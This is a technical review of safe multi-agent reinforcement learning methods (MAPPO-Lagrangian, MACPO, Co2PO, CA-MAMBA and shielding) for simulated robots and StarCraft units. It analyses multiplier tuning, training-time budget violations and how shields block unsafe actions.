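Return early in training doesn't measure how many states a team visits. On these tasks, a team can raise its return by exceeding the speed limit, without trying a wider range of movements. Aydeniz and colleagues also judge exploration mainly from curves of reward and cost.

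A direct measurement would record the states that the agents visit during training, while they still draw their actions at random. *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration* (Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli, 2025) distinguishes three ways to summarise such a record: the entropy of each agent's own states, the entropy of all agents' visits pooled together, and the entropy of joint states, where a joint state is the location of every agent at the same moment. The table gives these entropies, in bits, for an invented case of two agents in four rooms.

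| Behaviour | Each agent | Pooled | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| They tour all four rooms together | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each keeps to its own two rooms | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Each roams all four rooms independently | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The second team will never solve a task that needs both agents in the same room, although its pooled and joint entropies equal the first team's. Zamboni and colleagues found a similar failure in a test where one agent had to hold a door open for another. Agents trained for joint entropy scored well on that measure but did not cover the space in a coordinated way. The number of joint states also grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents with 100 possible positions each have a million joint positions, and a 50-step episode can visit at most 50 of them.

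*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), a later study by Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, mapped where rovers went at several points in training. Rovers with a bonus for their own new observations, like E2C's, clustered in the same areas and failed to observe the only site when it needed every rover at once. Rovers with a bonus based on the team's joint observations covered more ground and solved the task. The study had no safety costs, so it doesn't show how either bonus would work under a penalty.

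To test whether a penalty suppresses exploration, researchers could train the same team with several fixed values of λ, leaving all other settings unchanged. They would count how many distinct joint states the team reaches, how many of those are safe, and how often the agents cooperate as the task requires. A penalty working as intended would remove only unsafe states as λ increases. If safe states in which the agents cooperate also disappeared, the critics would have direct evidence that the penalty suppresses useful exploration.

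## Whether the standard methods are too cautious or badly tuned

MAPPO-Lagrangian finished Patel and Truong's speed tasks with an average cost of 1.54 out of a permitted 25, so its robots could have broken the speed limit about 23 more times per episode. Patel and Truong call its policies "overly conservative" and attribute this to the way penalties work. But badly chosen multiplier settings or too short a training run could have the same effect.

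### What an unspent budget is worth

In an episode of 1,000 steps, 23 more steps above the limit would add little reward by themselves. A larger budget helps mainly because it lets a team run closer to the limit. A robot's speed varies from step to step, so one that almost never exceeds the limit has to average well below it.

On the half-cheetah, the reward is roughly the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. Shmueli and Shperberg report a speed limit of 3.227 m/s for the two-agent version. If the robot's speed is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, it must average 1.29 m/s below the limit to exceed it on only 5 steps of a 1,000-step episode. If 25 steps are allowed, it can average 0.98 m/s below the limit, which adds about 310 to the reward per episode. This gain would be smaller with a steadier gait.

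A team can also leave part of its budget unspent without performing worse. In Shmueli and Shperberg's battle between two groups of eight soldiers, MAPPO-Lagrangian had a cost budget of 4. After five million steps, its cost was 1.1 and it won 99% of battles, so sacrificing more soldiers could barely have raised its win rate.

### Two sets of settings

Patel and Truong gave the baselines SafePO's standard settings where these existed, and chose different ones for Co2PO.

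| Setting | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | 0.78 | 0.1 |
| Step size of λ | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.00009 | 0.0005 |
| Critic learning rate | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier settings might explain a difference between the two methods, but a bonus for random actions can't, because neither method has one. A team with zero cost is 25 under budget, so under the plain update the baseline's λ falls by 0.00025 each time and takes 3,120 updates to get from 0.78 to zero. With Co2PO's step size, it would take 63 updates from 0.78, or eight from Co2PO's own starting value.

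SafePO's single-agent methods move λ much faster. *Lagrangian Methods* lists a learning rate of 0.035 with the Adam optimiser. When the overrun keeps the same sign, Adam moves λ by about 0.035 per update, however large the overrun is. At that rate λ would fall from 0.78 to zero in about 23 updates. A multiplier that hardly moves is therefore the result of the chosen settings, not of the Lagrangian method itself.

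### How far the baseline's multiplier could move

The published algorithm moves λ even more slowly than the plain update does. Gu and colleagues scale down the overrun and add a second term:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [(1 − γ)(V − d) + Σ ρ A_C])

Here η is the step size, V is the cost critic's average prediction, and ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one. The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and the program averages it over the batch. This average estimates how the latest policy change has affected cost. It is close to zero until the policy changes, and can then raise or lower λ.

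When γ is 0.96, the factor 1 − γ makes the first term 25 times smaller than in the plain update. A team with zero cost then lowers λ by 0.00001 per update, so λ would take 78,000 updates to fall from 0.78 to zero.

Another problem is that V is a discounted cost, so it can't exceed 25 on the speed tasks. With a budget of 25, the first term can't show an overrun unless the critic overestimates the cost.

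The number of updates depends on the rollout length, which is how many steps each copy of the simulator runs before the policies learn from them. Patel and Truong ran 16 copies for three million steps in total. They made ten passes over each batch, splitting it into two halves on each pass, but don't state the rollout length. *Safe Policy Optimization*, the guide to an older version of SafePO, gives 200 steps for the speed tasks. A length of 1,000 is also plausible, because the earliest checkpoint in Patel and Truong's results comes at 16,000 steps, or 1,000 per copy.

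The table shows the lowest value λ could reach by the end of training in each case. It omits the second term of the published rule.

| Rollout length | When λ changes | Number of changes | Lowest λ, plain update | Lowest λ, published scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | once per batch | 937 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 200 | every half-batch, every pass | 18,740 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | once per batch | 187 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
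| 1,000 | every half-batch, every pass | 3,740 | 0 | 0.74 |

The costs that Patel and Truong report make it unlikely that λ reached zero after about half a million steps, as it would with 200-step rollouts and frequent plain updates. The team would then have trained almost like plain MAPPO from that point on. Their plain MAPPO runs, which used the same learning rates as MAPPO-Lagrangian, ended hundreds of steps over the budget, but MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed low throughout. With 1,000-step rollouts, λ would reach zero only after 2.5 million steps, so the costs don't rule out that case.

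In the other six cases, λ stays above 0.5 throughout. Which case applies depends on SafePO's team code, but the baseline was probably close to a fixed penalty. The Def-MARL paper reaches a similar conclusion about the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code, where the step size is a hundred times smaller still.

The comparison with MAPPO also helps to rule out slow learning as the cause of the unused budget. A team trained with MAPPO, which has no penalty, learned to run far above the limit with the same learning rates and number of steps.

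### Ten times the training

Shmueli and Shperberg ran both standard methods for ten million steps with SafePO's default settings, using two budgets on each of three speed tasks. A larger budget should lead to a higher final cost if λ adjusted properly, but should make little difference if λ hardly moved. The figures are averages over three runs, or two for MACPO on the half-cheetah with a budget of 25.

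| Task and budget | MAPPO-Lagrangian: return at 1M | Return at 10M | Cost at 10M | MACPO: return at 1M | Return at 10M | Cost at 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, two agents, 5 | 775 | 1,138 | 0.1 | 181 | 1,317 | 5.0 |
| Half-cheetah, two agents, 25 | 791 | 1,141 | 0.0 | 207 | 1,374 | 22.0 |
| Ant, two agents, 0.2 | 520 | 1,549 | 0.1 | 299 | 859 | 1.2 |
| Ant, two agents, 25 | 439 | 1,580 | 1.4 | 268 | 798 | 10.5 |
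| Ant, four agents, 1 | 552 | 1,723 | 0.4 | 315 | 1,098 | 3.4 |
| Ant, four agents, 25 | 562 | 1,866 | 0.1 | 374 | 1,287 | 23.6 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost hardly changed with the budget. On the two-agent ant, a budget 125 times larger raised the cost from 0.1 to 1.4. On the four-agent ant, the return was 8% higher with the larger budget, which is more than the variation between runs. But the cost was lower with the larger budget, so the team didn't get the extra reward by using more of it.

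The costs are better evidence of a nearly fixed penalty than the returns are. A robot with a very steady gait would earn about the same return with a budget of 5 as with 25, even if its multiplier λ worked perfectly. But if λ had reached zero, the teams would have had no reason to stay below the speed limit, so λ was probably still well above zero after ten million steps.

This fits the older guide's defaults of 32 simulator copies and 200-step rollouts, which give 1,562 batches in ten million steps. With one plain update per batch, λ could fall by at most 0.39 over all those batches, half its starting value.

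MACPO's cost did rise with the budget, from 5.0 to 22.0 on the half-cheetah and from 3.4 to 23.6 on the four-agent ant. The tasks therefore allow a team to use its budget, and a method that recalculates the weight at every update can do so.

### Low return and low cost have different causes

After one million steps, both standard methods had costs near zero on every task. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute this to robots that have not yet learned to move, rather than to caution. With a cost budget of 25, MAPPO-Lagrangian's return on the two ants more than tripled between one and ten million steps, while its cost stayed at 1.4 or below.

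Patel and Truong stopped training at three million steps, when their two ant teams had returns of 1,038 and 1,253. Short training therefore caused much of the teams' shortfall in return. With longer training, their returns rose, but they still didn't use their budget.

MAPPO-Lagrangian was more clearly over-conservative on the half-cheetah task, and longer training did not fix it. With a budget of 25, its return reached only 1,141 after ten million steps, about a third of what a robot could get by running exactly at the limit. MACPO's return was 20% higher within the same budget. CA-MAMBA's was more than twice as high, also within the budget and with a tenth of the steps, although its learned simulator gives it many more practice episodes.

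However, a fixed weight of 0.78 doesn't fully explain why the robot is so slow. A robot moving at a third of the speed limit could run somewhat faster without incurring any cost, so an accurate cost critic would not penalise it for speeding up. Rescaling is one possible explanation. SafePO's single-agent programs rescale reward and cost advantages to the same spread before combining them. If the team version does this too, the rescaling magnifies any remaining errors in the critic's estimates once violations become rare. With λ at 0.78, such errors could make up 38% of the variance in the combined advantage. The penalty would then slow learning by adding noise, even when the robot is in no danger of breaking the limit.

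The half-cheetah results also differ between the two studies. Patel and Truong's MAPPO-Lagrangian ended with a return of 1,882 after three million steps, 65% more than Shmueli and Shperberg's after ten million. Part of the gap may arise because Patel and Truong tested the policies without random actions, while Shmueli and Shperberg averaged over training episodes, which include them. Even so, the gap is far larger than Co2PO's 7% lead, so a lead of that size could depend on how a research group runs the baseline.

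### Would Co2PO's settings have helped the baseline?

Co2PO without its blackboard is the closest thing to a retuned MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its agents can't communicate, but it keeps Co2PO's faster multiplier and higher policy learning rate. In the ablations, its feasible returns were almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's.

Letting λ move did not raise the return on either task tested. This is the best evidence against the idea that Co2PO did better only because the method it was compared with had poor settings, but it comes from one combination of settings and three seeds. This version of Co2PO also trains a hazard predictor, which could have cancelled out a gain from better tuning.

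The policy learning rate may matter more on the ants. Patel and Truong trained HAPPO at Co2PO's higher rate and MAPPO at the baseline's, both without a cost constraint. HAPPO's final return was 47% higher than MAPPO's on the two-agent ant and 32% higher on the four-agent ant, but 4% to 6% lower on the half-cheetahs. The two methods also update their agents differently and use different critic learning rates, so this is only weak evidence that a higher policy learning rate would help a penalised team.

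### MACPO's low returns are not due to caution

MACPO has no starting λ or step size to set badly, yet with a budget of 25 and ten million steps, its return on the ant tasks was 49% lower than MAPPO-Lagrangian's with two agents and 31% lower with four. MACPO also used far more of the budget, so excess caution can't explain its lower return.

Its StarCraft results suggest that it has trouble learning the task when the limit is very tight. Shmueli and Shperberg tested it on twelve maps, with a budget of zero and with a larger budget of 1 or 4. On four maps, it won no battles after five million steps with the zero budget, but won 82% to 100% with the larger one.

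MACPO's recovery step is a likely cause. With a budget of zero, the method exceeds its limit whenever it predicts any cost, and it then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward. A team that keeps recovering never learns to win, and on these maps a team that doesn't win also incurs the full cost. This failure comes from the method itself. But on six other maps, including the one with eight soldiers per side, MACPO won no battles with either budget, so a looser limit is often not enough.

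### The same penalty on the MultiGoal tasks

A nearly fixed penalty can also be too weak. On the two MultiGoal levels with hazards, MAPPO-Lagrangian ended far over the same budget of 25, with a cost of 76 on the harder one. A working multiplier should have risen in response, but under the plain update, an overrun of 51 raises λ by only 0.00051. If λ changed once per 1,000-step rollout, it would rise by about 0.1 over the whole run.

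The published rule would do worse. A cost of 76 spread evenly over 1,000 steps is a discounted cost of about 1.9, so the first term would put the team at 23 below its limit and lower λ, even though the team's undiscounted cost was three times that limit.

A faster multiplier did not solve these tasks either. With a similar overrun, Co2PO's λ could have risen by about 5 in the same number of updates, but its teams still ended far over the budget.

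### A sweep that would settle it

No published study appears to have varied λ systematically for MAPPO-Lagrangian on the speed tasks. Def-MARL's developers tested MAPPO-Lagrangian on other tasks, and Shmueli and Shperberg tested λ with CA-MAMBA. With λ fixed at 1, CA-MAMBA's cost on the half-cheetah was about as low as the baseline's in Patel and Truong's tests, which again suggests that the baseline's penalty was nearly fixed.

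A decisive test would run MAPPO-Lagrangian with twelve multiplier settings on all four speed tasks, with a budget of 25:

- λ held at 0, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 0.78 or 2 for the whole run
- λ learned by the plain update from a start of 0.1 or 0.78, with a step size of 0.00001, 0.0005 or 0.005

Each setting would need to be run at both policy learning rates, 0.00009 and 0.0005, with at least five seeds, which makes 480 runs. Shmueli and Shperberg report that MAPPO-Lagrangian takes 0.7 hours per million steps on the half-cheetah task with one graphics card. If the other tasks take as long, 480 runs of three million steps would take about 1,000 hours on one card, or just over five days on eight.

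The researchers should record λ throughout and repeat the best settings with new seeds so that they don't mistake a lucky run for a good setting. They should also continue the best runs to ten million steps, because the ants were still improving at three million. Co2PO would need the same amount of tuning for a fair comparison.

If a fixed weight below 0.78 gave a clearly higher return within the budget, the baseline was badly tuned. If a fixed weight did well but no learned λ matched it, the update rule would be at fault. If no setting improved on the baseline's return, tuning λ would not help, and Co2PO's communication would explain more of its lead.

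## Whether agents may exceed the budget while they learn

Patel and Truong designed Co2PO so that the trained policy is safe, and they accept that agents may exceed the budget during training in return for faster learning. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) instead defines safe learning as keeping to the safety rule both during and after training.

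### Who bears the cost of a violation

A robot that runs too fast in a simulator harms no one. Patel and Truong trained only in simulators, as did Shmueli and Shperberg. Judging only the final policy is reasonable in that setting, provided that the policy stops learning before anyone uses it and that the simulator's costs match the real ones.

With a physical robot, the right measure depends on the kind of damage. If a part breaks above a certain load, the peak cost matters most. If damage builds up as wear, the total excess (the cost above the budget, summed over all episodes) matters. If each accident does separate harm, the number of accidents matters. With a budget of 25, a hundred episodes at a cost of 35 have the same total excess as one episode at 1,025, but a robot might survive the hundred episodes and break in the single one.

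In live infrastructure, such as a mobile network or a city's traffic lights, violations affect people who never agreed to be in an experiment. These systems may also keep learning for as long as they run, in which case there is no finished policy to judge separately from the learning process.

Patel and Truong acknowledge that Co2PO's peak violations may be unacceptable in some real systems and call for open reporting of violations during training.

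### What Co2PO's extra return cost

Patel and Truong tested the policies at regular checkpoints during training. The table shows Co2PO's results on the four speed tasks, where the budget was 25 and training lasted three million steps.

| Task | Time to feasible (steps) | Share of training | Test episodes over budget | Peak cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, two agents | 1.70 million | 57% | 30% | 133 |
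| Half-cheetah, six agents | 1.61 million | 54% | 29% | 154 |
| Ant, two agents | 2.81 million | 94% | 45% | 133 |
| Ant, four agents | 2.53 million | 84% | 42% | 126 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian's time to feasible was 16,000 steps, the first checkpoint, on all four tasks. None of its test episodes exceeded the budget.

"Time to feasible" probably means the point after which the cost stays within the budget. Two other results show that it is not the first checkpoint within the budget. Plain MAPPO has no time to feasible on these tasks, although some of its early checkpoints were within the budget. MACPO has a time of 2.9 million steps on the six-agent half-cheetah, although only 1% of its test episodes were over the budget.

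On that reading, Co2PO's teams started within the budget because they were still slow, exceeded it as they sped up, and came back under it later. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, the teams were over budget for about half the time before they settled. On the ants, the violations lasted until training was more than four-fifths complete, although Patel and Truong describe them as "confined to early training".

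The size of the violations is less certain. Patel and Truong's main text gives Co2PO a mean peak cost of 231 on the speed tasks, but the per-task peaks in their appendix average about 137. The figures for other methods also differ: MACPO's mean peak is 79 in the text and 7.5 in the appendix, and MAPPO-Lagrangian's is 2 in the text and 3.5 in the appendix. Averaging each seed's own peak could explain why some figures are higher in the text, but not why MAPPO-Lagrangian's is lower. By either figure, Co2PO's peak was between five and nine times the budget.

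These numbers all come from test episodes. Patel and Truong don't report the cost during training, when the harm would occur on a real system.

Tolerating violations was probably not enough to produce Co2PO's 7% lead in return. The version without a blackboard started with the same light penalty, so it probably exceeded the budget too, but it had no such lead.

### Fewer steps, more excess

CA-MAMBA learns mostly in its own simulator, so it needs fewer steps in the real environment. In most of Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft tests, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed at least ten times as many real steps to match both CA-MAMBA's cost and its win rate.

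On the two-agent ant with a budget of 25, Shmueli and Shperberg also added up the cost of training.

| Measure | CA-MAMBA | MACPO |
|---|---|---|
| Excess over the first million steps | about 14,500 | almost none |
| Total cost of the whole run | 23,000 over 1 million steps | 93,000 over 10 million steps |
| Return at the end of the run | 1,836 | 798 |

Which method did less harm depends on what counts as harm. If every step above the speed limit is harmful, CA-MAMBA reached a better policy with a quarter of the harm. If only cost above the budget is harmful, MACPO did much less harm over the first million steps, but its robot had barely learned to move by then, which partly explains the difference.

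With episodes of 1,000 steps, CA-MAMBA's cost over the whole of training averages about 23 per episode, which is within the budget of 25. The early episodes had almost no cost, which offset the later ones that went over budget. Most of the excess occurred between 600,000 and 900,000 steps.

Much of this excess was avoidable. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had a return of 836 with a cost of zero, and that return was about the same as MACPO's after ten million steps. A designer satisfied with it could have stopped training then. The same isn't true of the other two speed tasks, where CA-MAMBA's return after 100,000 steps was still well below MACPO's final return.

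CA-MAMBA's savings in steps are most valuable on a real system, where each step takes time and money, but its budget violations would also do real damage there. In a simulator, saving steps matters less than saving computing time. On the half-cheetah, a million steps take about 4.5 hours with CA-MAMBA, more than six times as long as with MAPPO-Lagrangian.

### Why a learned penalty needs violations

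Some excess is unavoidable if λ starts near zero and has to be learned, because λ rises only when the team is over budget. With step size η, the update rule implies

total excess ≥ (final λ − starting λ) / η

At CA-MAMBA's step size of 0.00004 per unit of excess, λ can reach 0.5 only if the team goes over budget by at least 12,500 in total. A larger step size reduces this minimum, and a higher starting value can remove it. MAPPO-Lagrangian's λ started almost eight times higher than Co2PO's, which probably explains much of the difference in their violations. But a heavy penalty from the start can stop a team from learning the task, as it did with Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft soldiers.

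The cost critic needs examples of violations too, since it can't learn to predict a danger that isn't in its data. A team can avoid violations from the first step only if its knowledge of the danger comes from another source, such as a simulator or a model supplied by the designer.

### How a shield replaces an unsafe action

A shield is a program that uses such a model to predict the result of an action and replaces the action if that result would be unsafe. Researchers first developed shields for single agents and extended them to teams in 2021. Xiao and colleagues' version is called dynamic shielding.

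1. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, for example "agents never collide".
2. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps.
3. When agents come close together, the program merges their shields into one that takes all their positions into account. When they move apart, it splits the shield again to save computation.
4. Each shield works out from which states its agents can stay safe for the rest of the k steps, whatever the environment does.
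5. If the agents' chosen actions lead to such a state, the shield lets them through. Otherwise it substitutes safe ones, and the learner penalises the agents whose actions it had to replace.
6. The program computes a new shield when the old one expires or an agent is about to leave the area it covers.

Unlike a multiplier, the shield acts before the violation and doesn't have to learn a weight first.

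Shielded teams had no collisions in any test when the model of the agents' motion was known. In one task, 12 agents had to reach landmarks without colliding. Shielded teams had a return of −129, while teams trained with a fixed collision penalty had a return of −141 and about 38 collisions. None of the baselines used a learned multiplier.

Xiao and colleagues prove that each shield keeps the agents safe while it lasts, but they don't prove that the next shield will have a safe action available. For example, a car that needs 40 metres to stop will hit a wall 30 metres away, but a shield with a one-second lookahead may not predict the crash. The lookahead therefore has to be long enough for the agents to stop.

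### Where the safety model comes from

Xiao and colleagues also tested a version that learns its model of the agents' motion. The agents first collected 300,000 rollouts by acting at random, with no shield. Violations still occur, but in this earlier phase, so this version would be a poor choice for a physical robot.

With the learned model, the share of safe steps stayed above 90% for teams of four and eight agents, so up to one step in ten could still involve a collision. Errors in the model are one likely cause, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address how such errors build up. But this test also removed the agents' ability to brake, which may have contributed.

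A shield can allow for an imperfect model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses samples to estimate a range for the probability of each outcome, then permits only policies that are safe enough under the worst probabilities in that range. This guarantees safety with high confidence. With few samples, the range is wide and the shield has to be strict, which lowers the return, but the return recovers as more samples come in. The method is for single agents and still needs a safe way to collect the samples.

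### How a cautious shield blocks exploration

A shield can be over-conservative, much as a penalty can. Xiao and colleagues found this in an earlier design, factored shielding, which divides the space into fixed regions, each with its own shield. The shields don't share information, so an agent at a border may have to wait even if the next region has room. Both designs prevented all collisions on grid maps, but agents took more steps to reach their goals with the fixed regions.

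Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured the effect of caution more directly. Their agents can't communicate, and they see only nearby cells of a grid. Each agent's shield tracks the situations that fit what the agent has seen and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. The permissive version works out safe moves separately for each combination of the agents' observations. The cautious version doesn't separate situations this way, so its agents can often only stay put.

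In the table, two agents move at random on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles and can see two cells away.

| Shield | Runs with a collision | Both agents reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% |
| Cautious | 0% | 5% |
| Permissive | 0% | 93% |

Both shields are perfectly safe, but agents succeed less often under the cautious one than with no shield. On a smaller grid, agents trained under the cautious shield did only slightly better than agents moving at random under the same shield. Patel and Truong attribute this suppressed exploration to penalties, but no penalty was involved here.

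The permissive shield needs enough information to work. With three agents that could see only one cell away, it failed to find a guaranteed safe action in 41% of runs. When they could see two cells away, the failure rate fell to 2%.

Agents did best when they trained under the permissive shield, or trained without a shield and had the permissive one added afterwards. A designer with a good simulator could therefore train agents without a shield and add one before deployment in the real world.

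A well-chosen shield can also help an agent learn. In a single-agent test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent had to avoid an adversary. Without a shield, it never learned to do so, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

### Promises between agents

Even a shield with a perfect model can be too cautious if each agent has to allow for anything its teammates might do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The result is unsafe only if both choose 1, and the team earns most if agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

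| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Safe? | Independent shields | Agent 2 promises to choose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | allowed | allowed |
| 1 | 0 | yes, and best | blocked | allowed |
| 0 | 1 | yes | blocked | blocked |
| 1 | 1 | no | blocked | blocked |

An independent shield blocks 1 for both agents because the other agent might choose it too. If agent 2's shield restricts agent 2 to 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1. Adalat and colleagues call a set of such guarantees, one for each agent, a contract.

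Before training, their program lists possible contracts and keeps those whose promises together guarantee the safety rule. It then checks that each agent can be given a set of permitted actions so that any combination of the agents' choices keeps all the promises at every step. During training, the program tries each contract that passed for several episodes at a time and increasingly uses those with the highest returns. It switches contracts only between episodes, so the guarantee holds throughout training. The agents don't need to communicate while acting, as long as each can work out its permitted actions from what it observes.

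The earlier *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) also uses promises, but it lets each agent rely only on agents before it in a fixed order. Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together, so two agents can rely on each other.

On three of six test tasks, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen safety rule. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. The rule requires the runner always to have a way back until it reaches the goal. An independent shield has to keep the runner away from the doors, because a teammate might step off a plate. Under the contract, the other two promise to stay on their plates, so the runner can cross. On the tasks where independent shields were possible, contracts earned more reward than those shields and came close to a shield with central control.

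The guarantee requires a finite model that is exact in everything relevant to safety. The tests used two or three agents in small worlds, mostly grids, with up to 12,001 contracts for a single task. The best safe policy stays available only if some contract on the list permits it.

### Return, violations and steps side by side

The two-agent ant with a budget of 25 is the closest thing to a common test. Patel and Truong report the best returns from any checkpoint within the budget, while Shmueli and Shperberg report returns from the end of training.

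| Method | Study | Return within budget | Violations in training | Real steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | Patel and Truong | 1,315 | no test episodes over budget | 3 million |
| Co2PO | Patel and Truong | 1,418 | 45% of test episodes over budget | 3 million |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | Shmueli and Shperberg | 1,580 | total not reported | 10 million |
| MACPO | Shmueli and Shperberg | 798 | almost no excess in the first million steps | 10 million |
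| CA-MAMBA | Shmueli and Shperberg | 1,836 | excess of about 14,500 | 1 million |
| Shields | none | not tested | not tested | not tested |

CA-MAMBA had the highest return and needed the fewest steps, but its return varied widely between runs (standard deviation 678). Its violations can't be ranked against Co2PO's because one study reports total excess and the other reports a share of test episodes. Neither study tested the other's method.

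The shielding studies used different tasks and did not include MAPPO-Lagrangian or MACPO. Adalat and colleagues ran versions of the Lagrangian method in which each agent learns separately, but they plotted the violations without giving totals.

A shield for the ant would need a model that predicts the robot's speed from the forces on its joints. It would also have to count violations, since the budget permits 25 per episode. CA-MAMBA already learns a model of the robot, but its models tend to underestimate real cost, so a shield that relied on one would probably fail to block some violations.
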